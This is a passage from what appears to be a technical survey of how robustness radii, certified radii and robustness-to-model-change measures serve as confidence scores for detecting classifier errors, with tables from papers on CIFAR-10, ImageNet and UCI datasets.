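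Their main search method, RR-BS, uses an old and simple attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attack computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would make the predicted label less likely, then shifts each value in that direction by the same amount, r. RR-BS doubles r until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the search range to narrow down the smallest r that changes it. This takes one gradient computation and 25 runs of the network per image. The search needs only the predicted label, so it works on new images whose true label is unknown.

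A faster version, RR-Fast, replaces the doubling and halving with a straight-line forecast. It shifts the image by 0.01 in the harmful direction, records how much each rival label has caught up, and assumes that the rivals keep gaining at the same rate. For each rival, the estimated distance is

lead of the top label / rate at which the lead shrinks,

and the estimated radius is the smallest of these distances. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 0.7 and "fox" by 1.5, and the small shift reduces the leads to 0.5 and 0.9. The lead over "dog" shrinks by 20 per unit of distance and would be gone at 0.035. The lead over "fox" shrinks by 60 per unit and would be gone at 0.025. The estimated radius is 0.025, even though "dog" was the runner-up. RR-Fast never checks that the label really changes at that distance, so its estimate can be too small as well as too large.

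Yan and Weng compared these methods with FAB and DeepFool, two established searches for small perturbations, and with a version of RR-BS that uses PGD, a stronger attack that takes many small gradient steps. They tested on a WideResNet, a ResNet with wider layers, which they had trained on CIFAR-10 with their own method.

| Score | AUROC | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.937 | 952 |
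| RR-Fast | 0.957 | 825 |
| RR-BS | 0.959 | 60 |
| RR-BS with PGD | 0.965 | 9 |
| FAB | 0.963 | 18 |
| DeepFool | 0.958 | 6 |

Every radius estimate beat the softmax score at detecting errors, and the crudest one did almost as well as the slowest. Putting the images in roughly the right order apparently matters much more than estimating each radius accurately. This is encouraging for certified radii, since a bound that is too low by a similar factor for every image would preserve the order, although one that is much looser for some images than for others would not.

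### Radius against softmax score

The comparison came out differently on other datasets. CIFAR-100 is a benchmark like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

| Dataset and network | Training | AUROC, radius | AUROC, softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Standard | 0.926 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | RAT | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | RAT | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | RAT | 0.893 | 0.894 |
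| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | RAT | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | RAT | 0.847 | 0.868 |

The two scores in the first row come from separate experiments in the paper, so they may not be from the same trained network. In the other rows, both scores come from networks with the same training.

The radius does better than the softmax score with ten classes, about equally well with a hundred, and worse with a thousand. On CIFAR-100, the softmax score is slightly better on AUROC, but the radius is slightly better on the paper's two other measures. On ImageNet, the radius is worse on all three. *RAT* nevertheless claims to outperform every competing confidence score on all combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet, this is true only of the RAT-trained network's softmax score. That network's radius did worse than an ordinary network's softmax score, which reached 0.864.

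The number of classes may explain the pattern. The radius measures the distance to one rival class, while the softmax score falls with the strength of all the rivals together. If a photograph could show any of thirty similar breeds of dog, the boundary with each breed may be fairly distant, but the chances of error add up. The bounds for logistic regression show the same effect, since the range of probabilities that fit a given radius widens with the number of classes. But the ImageNet experiment also differed in other ways. For example, Yan and Weng started from a trained network instead of training one from scratch.

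To catch 95% of the WideResNet's errors on CIFAR-10, a user who ranks predictions by radius also has to reject 14% of the correct ones. Ranking by softmax score raises this to 34% on average, although that figure varied widely between runs. The network is right on 97.6% of images, so 10,000 images contain about 240 errors. Catching 228 of them by radius means also flagging about 1,340 correct predictions. About 85% of the flagged labels are therefore right, so a label with a small radius is worth checking but is still probably right.

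Yan and Weng also compared the methods on only the predictions with high softmax scores, where errors are hardest to spot. As they raised the minimum score, every method got worse at separating correct predictions from errors, but the radius declined less than the others. This is better evidence for the view than the overall AUROC, because it suggests the radius contains information about errors that the softmax score does not. They also tested images from CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption such as blur and noise, and report that their method beat the other confidence scores on every kind.

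### Training networks to separate right from wrong

If errors already tend to be near the boundary, training might move them closer still. Yan and Weng began with adversarial training, which searches for the small perturbation that most increases the loss on each training image, then trains the network on the perturbed image. This pushes the boundary away from the images. They then reversed the method by searching for the perturbation that most decreases the loss. If a misclassified image is just outside the region of its true class, this perturbation moves it inside, so the mistake adds little to the loss. The reversed method therefore allows images to stay close to the boundary.

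For a ResNet-18, they measured the median radius of correct and wrong predictions under each method, in units of 0.0001.

| Training | Median radius, correct | Median radius, wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training nearly quadrupled the median radius of correct predictions, but it also tripled the median radius of wrong ones. The network became harder to attack, but its radii became no more useful for detecting errors. A threshold chosen for one network would also fail on the other. For example, flagging every prediction with a radius below 5 units would catch only about half of the adversarially trained network's errors, but clearly more than half of the standard network's.

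*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on classifiers that can decline to answer, makes a similar point about other uncertainty scores. Adversarial training does not explicitly require the network to rank its predictions well, so accuracy under attack can rise while the ranking gets worse.

RAT (Radius Aware Training) combines the two methods. The true labels are known during training, so the program can check whether the network currently classifies each image correctly. It uses the perturbation that maximizes the loss for correctly classified images and the one that minimizes it for misclassified images, and adds the ordinary loss in both cases. This is meant to move correctly classified images away from the boundary while keeping misclassified ones close to it.

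Yan and Weng tested this on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, using the radius as the score. The AUROC was 0.926 with standard training, 0.955 with adversarial training, 0.950 with the reversed method and 0.959 with RAT. RAT's lead over plain adversarial training was smaller than the variation between runs. Adversarial training gave a clear gain over standard training, although it had given none on the ResNet-18.

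These results do not fit the explanation well. If adversarial training fails because it moves correct and wrong images in the same direction, neither it nor its reverse should have helped the WideResNet, yet both gave most of RAT's improvement. Something the methods share may be responsible, possibly Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Yan and Weng used Mixup in their RAT training but do not specify whether they also used it for the standard network in this comparison. On the WideResNet, Mixup without RAT raised the AUROC of the softmax score from 0.898 to 0.934, almost as much as RAT did. On the ResNet-110, however, Mixup lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.899, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

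### Tests with certified radii

All the results in *RAT* concern attack-estimated radii of ordinary networks. The certified radii of smoothed classifiers could rank errors better or worse.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that allow a partial test. Its aim was to speed up certification, but it also includes results from the standard procedure, run with 10,000 noisy copies per image on four benchmarks. The benchmarks include FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. For each benchmark, the paper gives the accuracy on images whose lower bound on the vote share was between 50% and 75%. These images have the smallest certified radii, up to 0.17 on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.25) and up to 0.07 on the other two (σ = 0.10).

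The paper does not report the accuracy for larger radii, but we can calculate a minimum from its other figures. We subtract the correct predictions in the low-radius band from all correct predictions that received a certificate, then divide by the number of images outside the band. Some of those images received no certificate, so the true accuracy is at least this high.

| Dataset | Images in the low band | Accuracy in the low band | Accuracy above it, at least |
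|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 4.8% | 45% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.0% | 42% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.7% | 15% | 40% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.8% | 15% | 31% |

On all four benchmarks, labels with larger certified radii were correct roughly twice as often as labels with smaller radii, or more. Certified radii therefore carry information about correctness, at least on ordinary test images. The table does not show whether they are more informative than softmax scores, and two groups are too few to calculate an AUROC.

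The same figures show that the vote share is not a calibrated probability. If it were, between 50% and 75% of the labels in the low band would be right. In fact fewer than half were right on every benchmark, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet only about one in seven. Most noisy copies of these images got the same label, and it was usually the wrong one. (Park and colleagues used α = 0.25 instead of the usual 0.001. With 10,000 copies this changes the bounds by a few percentage points at most, which is too little to account for the gap.)

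Like Ghiasi and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues found that deliberately altered images can get a wrong label with a large vote share. They searched around CIFAR-10 test images for inputs that a smoothed ResNet-110 with σ = 0.50 would mislabel. The true class averaged 66% of the vote on the unaltered images, while the strongest wrong class averaged 82% on the altered images within a distance of 5. These shares correspond to radii of about 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong labels would typically look safer than the right ones.

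Some of these altered images had come to resemble another class, so their new labels were not clearly mistakes. Others had only lost the features of their own class, and nothing in them justified a high vote share.

SmoothMix, a training method proposed by Jeong and colleagues, lowers the vote shares of such inputs. It blends each training image with an altered version of itself, which makes up at most half of the blend. The more of the altered version a blend contains, the closer its target is to equal probabilities for all classes. Jeong and colleagues call this calibrating confidence, but they emphasize the gain in certified robustness. On CIFAR-10, for example, the average certified radius rose from the previous best of 0.720 to 0.737.

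### The nearest boundary point and natural change

Unlike an attacker's changes, accidental changes to an input are not aimed at the nearest point on the decision boundary. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the distance to that point is therefore a poor measure of how stable a prediction is in ordinary use. They propose modeling the errors that can occur in each application, such as the noise of a particular temperature sensor, and calculating the probability that such an error changes the label.

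Part of their objection is that the chance of a label change depends on the boundary's shape as well as its distance. Suppose an input has two features, both subject to random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the nearest boundary point is at distance 1. If the boundary is a straight line, the error changes the label 2.3% of the time. If it is a circle around the input, a large enough error in any direction changes the label, which happens 13.5% of the time, or about six times as often. Scher and Trügler also describe two inputs whose labels are equally likely to change although one input is much closer to the boundary, because only a narrow range of directions from that input leads across it.

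The likely direction of the error also matters, even for linear classifiers. Suppose the boundary is a straight line at distance 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the line but only 0.1 perpendicular to it. The label will practically never change. If the two standard deviations are swapped, it changes 2.3% of the time.

Scher and Trügler compared an input's distance from the decision boundary with the probability that random errors in the input would change its predicted label. They used two small datasets, classifying iris flowers with a random forest (a vote of many decision trees) and radar signals from the ionosphere with a neural network, and drew 10,000 random errors around each test input. The two measures' rankings of the inputs only partly agreed, and the level of agreement depended on the assumed size of the errors. Many inputs had almost no chance of changing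 label, and among these a greater distance from the boundary made no practical difference.

Their method needs too many samples for inputs with many features, such as photographs. It also measures only whether the label would change, and they set aside whether the original label was right. Their example is an insurance company that has to show it would have rejected a customer even if the data had been slightly different. The objection is therefore mainly about stability under natural changes. It bears on correctness when such changes cause errors, as when a faulty sensor moves an input across the boundary.

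The objection about shape applies only partly to certified radii from randomized smoothing, because they depend on a vote over noise in all directions, not on the nearest boundary point of the base classifier. In the example with two features, smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives a vote share of 97.7% for the straight boundary and 86.5% for the circle. The certified radii are 1.0 and 0.55, so the prediction that is more likely to change gets the smaller radius.

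The objection about direction still applies, because standard smoothing uses the same amount of noise in every direction, and natural changes are rarely that uniform. For example, a slightly longer exposure brightens a whole photograph. Raising all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by five steps on the 0-to-255 scale moves it by a Euclidean distance of about 1.1. That is more than the largest radius the standard procedure can certify at σ = 0.25, but a person would hardly notice the difference, and most labels would probably stay the same.

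## The view that robustness measures how much ignorance a prediction can survive

A classifier can be wrong about an unaltered input because what it learned does not fit the case. This can happen when one hospital trains a classifier on its own patients and another hospital uses it. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, therefore change the classifier instead of the input. They measure robustness as the size of the smallest change to the classifier that alters the predicted label.

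The usual uncertainty measures estimate how much uncertainty there is. Detavernier and De Bock argue that such estimates are least reliable when users need them most. Nobody knows how much the second hospital's patients differ from the first's until someone there has labeled many cases. But the model alone determines how much difference a prediction could survive. They propose trusting the predictions that could survive the most difference.

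The idea comes from the theory of imprecise probabilities, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. A credal classifier returns every label that is the most probable under at least one distribution in the set. Giorgio Corani and Marco Zaffalon observed in 2008 that ordinary classifiers do worse on inputs where a credal classifier returns several labels. This led De Bock and other researchers to enlarge the set until a second label appears and to use the size of the set at that point as a score.

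### Changing the model instead of the input

A certified radius covers changes to the input, not changes to the model. For example, suppose a linear classifier labels an input by the sign of 3x₁ + 4x₂. For the input (1, 1), the total is 7. Dividing 7 by the length of the weight vector, 5, gives the input's distance to the boundary, 1.4. Dividing 7 by the length of the input vector, about 1.41, gives the size of the smallest change to the weights that alters the label, about 4.95.

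For the input (10, 10), the total is 70 and the distance to the boundary is 14, but the smallest change to the weights that would flip the label is still 4.95. Moving the input ten times as far from the origin multiplies the radius by ten but makes the label no safer against errors in the learned weights.

De Bock's group changes a classifier's probabilities rather than its weights. Their original method needs a generative classifier, which assigns a probability to every combination of class and features, such as "ill, with fever, without cough". The classifier predicts the class whose joint probability with the observed features is highest. Most image networks don't meet this requirement because they provide only the probability of each class given the image.

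### Epsilon-contamination and the global measure

If p is the model's joint distribution, its epsilon-contamination is the set of all distributions of the form

(1 − ε) · p + ε · q,

where q can be any distribution at all. With ε = 0.1, nine tenths of the population follow the model and nothing is known about the other tenth. The global measure is the smallest ε for which some distribution in this set no longer favors the predicted label.

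The most damaging q puts all its probability on the observed features together with the runner-up class. Write a and b for the joint probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. Contamination lowers the first to (1 − ε) · a and changes the second to (1 − ε) · b + ε. The two are equal when ε/(1 − ε) = a − b. With δ for the gap a − b, solving for ε gives

global measure = δ / (1 + δ).

The gap δ is the probability of the observed features multiplied by the conditional gap, which is the difference between the probabilities of the top two classes given those features. Each case below has two classes.

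| Probability of the features | Probability of the top class, given the features | Conditional gap | δ | Global measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.107 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.00098 | 0.001 |

In a population of 100,000 patients, 20,000 have the features in the first row, 16,000 of them ill and 4,000 healthy. Adding 12,000 healthy patients with these features would produce a tie, and they would make up 10.7% of the enlarged population. Only 100 patients have the features in the last row, 99 of them ill. Adding 98 healthy patients with those features would produce a tie, and they would make up about 0.1% of the enlarged population.

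The measure is therefore small for rare combinations of features, even if the model is nearly certain. This is reasonable because a training set of 1,000 patients would contain about one with the features in the last row, so the model's 99% would rest on very little direct evidence. But if the model's probabilities are accurate, the label in the second row is wrong 40% of the time and the label in the last row only 1% of the time. The global measure still ranks the 60% label far above the 99% one.

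The measure also doesn't account for the size of the training set. Two models with the same probabilities get the same score, even if one learned them from a hundred patients and the other from a million. A Bayesian model would be less certain after learning from only a hundred.

Robustness to contamination guarantees that if the true distribution differs from the model's by less than the tolerated amount, the model's label is the one a perfectly informed classifier would choose. That label can still be wrong because of aleatoric uncertainty. A certified radius also gives a conditional guarantee, but the condition limits the attacker's perturbation rather than the model's error. An engineer can choose which perturbations to guard against, but can't choose the model's error or look it up.

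Detavernier and De Bock consider it an advantage that the user never has to decide which ε is correct. The tradeoff is that the measure, like a certified radius, can only be used to rank predictions.

### The local measure

Under the global measure, q can be any distribution, however implausible, while the local measure allows only changes to the model's parameters. Every model altered in this local way therefore has the same structure as the original.

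Detavernier and De Bock worked this out for the naive Bayes classifier, which assumes the features are independent within each class. The joint probability is then the product of the class's overall frequency and the frequency of each observed feature in that class. The local measure is the smallest ε that can change the label when each of these frequencies is contaminated separately, with the same ε.

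Suppose half of all patients are ill, and a symptom occurs in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. The joint probabilities for a patient with the symptom are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "ill" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for "healthy". With ε = 0.23, contamination can lower the share of ill patients to 38% and the frequency of the symptom among them to 62%. It can also raise the share of healthy patients to 62% and the frequency of the symptom among them to 38%. The two products are then equal, so the local measure is 0.23. In this case the global measure is also 0.23.

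The two measures diverge as the number of features grows. If there are 20 such symptoms and the patient has them all, the global measure falls to 0.006, because even ill patients rarely have all 20. The local measure rises to 0.36, because all 20 frequencies favor the same label.

With many features, some combinations can be thousands of times as frequent as others, while the conditional gap is often between 0.1 and 1. The global ranking therefore mostly follows how common each combination is. If all combinations were equally frequent, frequency would not affect the ranking.

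The local measure is also lower when a feature's value is rare, but it considers one feature at a time. If a single symptom occurs in 80% of ill patients and 4% of healthy ones, the model's probability for "ill" is 95% and the local measure is 0.29. If the symptom occurs in 2% of ill patients and 0.1% of healthy ones, the probability is again 95%, but the local measure is only 0.018.

A similar measure exists for generative forests, a version of the random forest that assigns joint probabilities. Each tree stores the share of the data that went each way at every split, and the local measure is computed by contaminating these shares.

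### Small training sets and shifted data

Detavernier and De Bock first tested both measures on artificial data with three classes and four features. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 examples. To create a distribution shift, they drew the training examples from a mixture of the test distribution and a random one, which made up 0%, 20% or 40% of the mixture. They trained 100 classifiers for each combination of training set size and shift, then used each measure to rank 1,000 test cases.

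As the training sets shrank and the shift grew, the uncertainty measures became worse at picking out correct predictions. The robustness measures became considerably worse only with 25 examples and a 40% shift. They also varied less from one training set to the next and were competitive even with 100 examples and no shift. The global measure did best when small training sets were combined with a shift.

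However, the experiment's design suited the robustness measures. The four features had only 72 possible combinations, so the global measure was not affected by the extreme rarity of each combination that comes with many features. The shift was also a contamination, the kind of error the measures are built to withstand.

### Fourteen real datasets

Detavernier and De Bock's *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (March 2026) compared the measures more broadly, on 14 datasets from the public UCI repository. The tasks included predicting credit decisions, breast cancer and students' grades, with 148 to 3,000 records per dataset. The classifiers were naive Bayes and generative forests.

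The comparison included six uncertainty measures. Three use the model's own class probabilities: one minus the top probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. These three produce the same ranking when there are only two classes, as in 10 of the 14 datasets. The other three require training ten more models on random resamples of the training data. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the average of their entropies, and epistemic uncertainty is total minus aleatoric uncertainty, which is large when the models disagree.

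Detavernier and De Bock scored each ranking by the area under its accuracy-rejection curve. The curve shows the accuracy of the remaining predictions as the user rejects more of them, starting with those ranked least reliable. The area is the average of these accuracies over all rejection rates. Suppose three of four predictions are right. If the user rejects the wrong one first, the accuracies are 75%, 100%, 100% and 100%, and the area is 0.94. If the user leaves the wrong one until last, they are 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%, and the area is 0.48. On average, a random order gives an area equal to the classifier's accuracy, so areas are comparable only for the same classifier on the same data.

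In the standard setting, the local measure had the largest area on 6 of 14 datasets for naive Bayes and on 7 of 14 for forests, more than any other measure. Detavernier and De Bock then made the task harder by training naive Bayes on only 50 examples and giving each feature value in those examples a 20% chance of being replaced with a wrong one. The local measure came first on 9 of 14 datasets.

Counting first places doesn't show how large the differences are. The following table gives the areas averaged over all 14 datasets, calculated from the paper's figures.

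| Measure | Naive Bayes, standard | Forests, standard | Naive Bayes, 50 corrupted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus top probability | 0.893 | 0.847 | 0.829 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.896 | 0.879 | 0.834 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.827 |
| Global robustness | 0.833 | 0.861 | 0.801 |
| Local robustness | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.842 |

For naive Bayes in the standard setting, the local measure ranked first most often, but using the model's top probability gave a higher average. The local measure had the highest average for forests and for naive Bayes with few and corrupted examples. This pattern matches the view's prediction that robustness should help most where the model's own probabilities are least trustworthy.

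The global measure did poorly for naive Bayes, perhaps because it is sensitive to rare features. Its worst result was on the SPECT Heart dataset, which has only 428 records but 22 features, giving at least four million possible combinations. Its area there was 0.57, compared with 0.95 for aleatoric uncertainty. Even with a perfect ranking, an area of 0.95 requires the classifier to be right at least 70% of the time, so rejecting predictions at random would have given an area of about 0.70 or more. Rejecting those with the lowest global robustness was therefore worse than rejecting at random. With forests, the global measure beat the top probability on 10 of 14 datasets, though it never came first.

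Many of the differences are too small to rely on. The lymphography dataset has 148 records, about 59 of them used for testing. The local measure scored higher there, 0.9507 to 0.9486, but a single wrong prediction moving about seven places in the ranking could account for that gap. Detavernier and De Bock had published a similar naive Bayes comparison in December 2025. On four of the 14 datasets, the local measure scored higher than entropy in one of the two papers and lower in the other.

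### Forests that are most wrong when most certain

*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, September 2026) reports accuracy at particular rejection rates, averaged over 11 datasets and ten runs. For forests, the figures show where robustness makes the largest difference.

| Predictions rejected | Accuracy of the rest, by top probability | By epistemic uncertainty | By local robustness |
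|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| 25% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| 90% | 81.4% | 91.7% | 90.2% |

The 10% of predictions with the highest top probabilities were right only 81.4% of the time, less often than the predictions that remained after rejecting the 10% with the lowest top probabilities. This is probably because some branches of a tree end with only a few training examples, all of one class, so the tree gives that class a probability near 1. The local robustness measure and epistemic uncertainty both largely avoided these errors, but epistemic uncertainty required training ten additional models, while the robustness measure needs only the original one.

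The same paper extends the local measure to other kinds of change. One version limits the total probability that can move between outcomes (total variation distance). Another limits each outcome's change relative to its original probability (chi-squared divergence), so rare outcomes can change less. The chi-squared version had the largest average area for naive Bayes, and the total variation version had the largest for forests. All three versions scored within about 0.01 of each other, and Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure because the ranking depended on the model and the rejection rate.

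### Combining robustness with uncertainty

A label can be robust but uncertain, like the 60% label with common features, or certain but fragile, like the 99% label with rare ones. *Robustness and uncertainty* (Detavernier and De Bock, December 2025) therefore combines a ranking by uncertainty with one by robustness, taking a weighted average of each prediction's two positions. The weight is the one that worked best on the training data. With equal weights, a prediction that is 10th by uncertainty and 40th by robustness has an average position of 25.

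For naive Bayes, the combination was usually the best ranking or a close second. On the larger of two solar flare datasets, entropy alone had an area of 0.860 and the global measure 0.869, while the combination had 0.884. On the breast cancer dataset, the combination raised the area only from 0.9968 to 0.9978, but with 10% of the predictions rejected, it more than halved the error rate among the rest.

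Combining the measures did not always help. On a dataset from a poll on healthy aging, entropy combined with either robustness measure did worse than both of its components. When Detavernier and De Bock used epistemic uncertainty instead of entropy, neither the combination nor epistemic uncertainty alone was clearly better.

The March paper repeats the test with a correction for overfitting the weight and reports that the combination won in most cases, but this is true only if ties count as wins.

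| Classifier and measures | Better than both measures | Equal to the better one | Worse than the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, aleatoric + global | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Naive Bayes, aleatoric + local | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Forests, total + global | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Forests, total + local | 2 | 9 | 3 |

The global measure did badly alone, but for naive Bayes it worked better in combination. This is probably because it depends on how common the features are, which the uncertainty measures do not use directly.

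For forests, the procedure rarely combined the two rankings. With the local measure, it put all the weight on one ranking in 12 of 14 datasets, and in three of those it chose the worse one. Detavernier and De Bock suspect overfitting. The procedure can also choose the wrong weight for naive Bayes. On one of the student datasets, it gave all the weight to uncertainty, when the best choice was to give almost all of it to local robustness. The resulting area was 0.931, compared with 0.944 for the local measure alone.

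### Continuous features and ordinary networks

The global measure is uninformative when features are continuous, because it is typically zero for every prediction. The probability that a patient's temperature is exactly 38.214 degrees is practically zero, so an arbitrarily small contamination concentrated on that value can change the label.

Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, avoid this by limiting how much a change to the model can multiply the odds between any two events. If the top class has probability p and the runner-up r, the label can change once the factor reaches p/r. They convert this into a score between 0 and 1:

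(p − r) / p.

This score needs only the class probabilities, so it works for any classifier that outputs them, including an ordinary neural network. But it no longer depends on how common the features are. For the three cases in the table of the global measure, the new scores are 0.75, 0.33 and 0.99, so the rare case now ranks first instead of last. With two classes, the score equals 2 − 1/p, where p is the top probability, so it always ranks predictions in the same order as p. It therefore cannot reveal errors that have a high softmax score. Lassance and De Bock warn that the score may favor overconfident predictions, and they recommend calibrating the model first.

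They found that the new score ranked predictions better than the local forest measure on datasets that mostly have continuous features. In the March comparison, however, the local measure ranked the forests' predictions better than the top probability did on nine of the ten two-class datasets. With two classes, the new score would have ranked them the same way as the top probability, so the local measure would have outperformed it on those nine datasets too. Lassance and De Bock mention earlier work's restriction to discrete features as one possible reason for such differences, but the question is open.

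They also used the score to choose between two models for each input. One version of this method was more accurate than the single best model on 11 of 15 datasets, each time by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The evidence for the global and local measures comes from small tables of discrete features. Detavernier and De Bock deleted the continuous features from datasets that had them, which probably made some classifiers less accurate. Their experiments used artificial shifts and no image classifiers. They consider images a promising next step because shifts are common there, but working with images would require a local measure for more complex models. The papers also do not compare robustness to model error against certified radii, or against the attack-estimated radii that detected errors well on CIFAR-10.

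## The view that the confidence score itself needs the guarantee

Many systems act on a classifier's softmax score as well as its label. A lender may use the score to set an interest rate, and a hospital may send every case that scores below 90% to a specialist. A certified radius does not protect these decisions, because an attacker can change the score without changing the label.

### Attacks that change only the scores

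Emde and colleagues searched for small perturbations that distort a network's confidence scores but keep every predicted label, so accuracy stays the same and monitoring it alone would not reveal the attack. On an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet, changing each pixel value by at most two steps on the 0-to-255 scale raised the expected calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23%.

The most damaging version of the attack requires the true labels, which a real attacker may not have. Two versions that use only the network's predictions still raised the error to about 24% and 25%. Adversarial training reduced the damage, but the resulting network was less well calibrated to begin with. Its error was 9.03% without an attack and 13.54% under the worst one.

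For a lender, distorted scores could mean unexpected defaults, or interest rates so high that customers go elsewhere. Emde and colleagues add that if the lender monitors calibration and takes the system offline whenever calibration deteriorates, an attacker can shut the system down by distorting the scores.

These results concern ordinary networks, not smoothed ones, and the perturbations were large by the standards of randomized smoothing. Changing every pixel value of a 224-by-224 color image by two steps moves it a Euclidean distance of about 3.0, roughly three times the largest radius that the standard procedure can certify at σ = 0.25. The experiment therefore does not show that a smoothed classifier's scores can collapse within its certified radius. If the classifier averages its scores over many noisy copies of the input, the average can change only gradually as the input changes.

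### A bound from the average score

Kumar and colleagues found little correlation between certified radii and softmax scores, so they proposed certifying the score directly. Their classifier uses the soft version of randomized smoothing and returns the class with the highest average score. The user picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and the procedure computes a radius within which the average score provably stays above that threshold.

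The simpler of their two bounds uses only the average. If e is a lower bound on the average score at x, then after a move of length d the average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − d/σ).

This is the formula of Cohen and colleagues with the average score in place of the vote share. The worst case is a function that scores 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and few networks behave like that. If a network gives all the noisy copies similar scores that average 0.55, the bound is the same as if 55% of them scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

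### A bound from the distribution of scores

The other bound also uses the spread of the scores. The engineer chooses score levels s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, and the program computes, for each level sⱼ, a lower bound qⱼ on the share of noisy copies that score at least sⱼ. After a move of length d, the average score is at least

s₁ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − d/σ) + the sum over j = 2, …, n of (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(qⱼ) − d/σ).

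Each term multiplies the gap between two adjacent levels by the share of copies that still reach the higher one. Suppose half the copies score 0.9 and the other half 0.6. All reach 0.6 and half reach 0.9, so the average is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75. With σ = 0.25, moving the input by 0.25 can lower the share that reaches 0.9 from 50% to as little as 16%, but the share that reaches 0.6 stays at 100%. Ignoring sampling error, the average is still at least 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.65. The bound from the average alone would be 0.37.

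The proof adapts a lemma about statistical tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Suppose half of the noisy cloud around x scores at least some level, such as 0.9. A worst-case function must also score half of the cloud that high, but it can be any half. When the input moves to x′, the share of high scores drops the most if those scores are on points that are common in the cloud around x and rare in the cloud around x′.

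For two Gaussian clouds with the same spread, the ratio of the old density to the new one depends only on the position along the line from x to x′. In the worst case, the high-scoring region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary perpendicular to that line, and the problem reduces to one bell curve. A single function can be the worst case for every level at once, with scores that fall in steps in the direction from x to x′. Because such a function could exist, no one can prove a better bound from the shares alone.

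### When every noisy copy scores 0.55

The difference between the two bounds is easiest to see if the base classifier gives every noisy copy a score of 0.55. In this example, σ is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5, α is 0.001, and there are 100,000 copies.

For the average-based bound, Kumar and colleagues allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which lowers the average from 0.55 to 0.544. The radius is then 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.544), or about 0.03.

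The distribution-based bound uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the sampling error at all score levels at once. It shows that at least 99.4% of all possible copies score 0.55 or more. The average stays above 0.5 as long as at least 90.9% of them score that high, since 0.55 × 0.909 = 0.5. The radius is 0.25 × (2.50 − 1.34), or about 0.29.

| Noisy copies | Radius from the average | Radius from the distribution |
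|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.028 | 0.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 0.031 | infinite |

More sampling hardly helps the average-based bound, because a function can average 0.55 and still drop to zero nearby. Knowing the exact distribution of scores rules that function out. If almost every point in the Gaussian cloud scores 0.55, then so does almost every point in any other Gaussian cloud, and the average stays the same.

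With 100,000 copies, covering all levels together roughly halves the possible radius. If the engineer had picked the level 0.55 in advance and used the exact interval from the standard smoothing procedure, the share would be at least 99.993% and the radius would be 0.62, which is finite only because the number of copies is finite. But nobody knows which level will matter before sampling.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues found that the distribution-based bound certified considerably more images at a given threshold than the average-based bound. To check that the inequality they had used for the average did not cause this gap, they repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with the raw sample average, which is higher than any valid lower bound. The average-based bound still did worse in most cases.

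They also certified the margin, which is the top class's score minus the highest rival score, averaged over the copies. If the average margin is above zero, the class has the highest average score. The margin suits problems with many classes, where a label can be well ahead with a score of 0.2 but would fail a threshold of 0.5. Requiring a positive margin gave slightly higher certified accuracy than requiring a score above 0.5.

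### The certified Brier score

A lender cannot tell from a bound on each score how reliable its scores are as a group. Emde and colleagues therefore combine the bounds on individual predictions into a worst case for a whole labelled test set. For every prediction, they need a certificate that the label will not change and an interval within which the score will stay. Kumar and colleagues derive upper as well as lower bounds, which can serve as the two ends of the interval.

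The Brier score is worst when an attack pushes the confidence score of every right prediction down to the lower end of its interval and that of every wrong prediction up to the upper end. The attack can do no more than this because the labels are fixed, so it cannot turn a right prediction into a wrong one.

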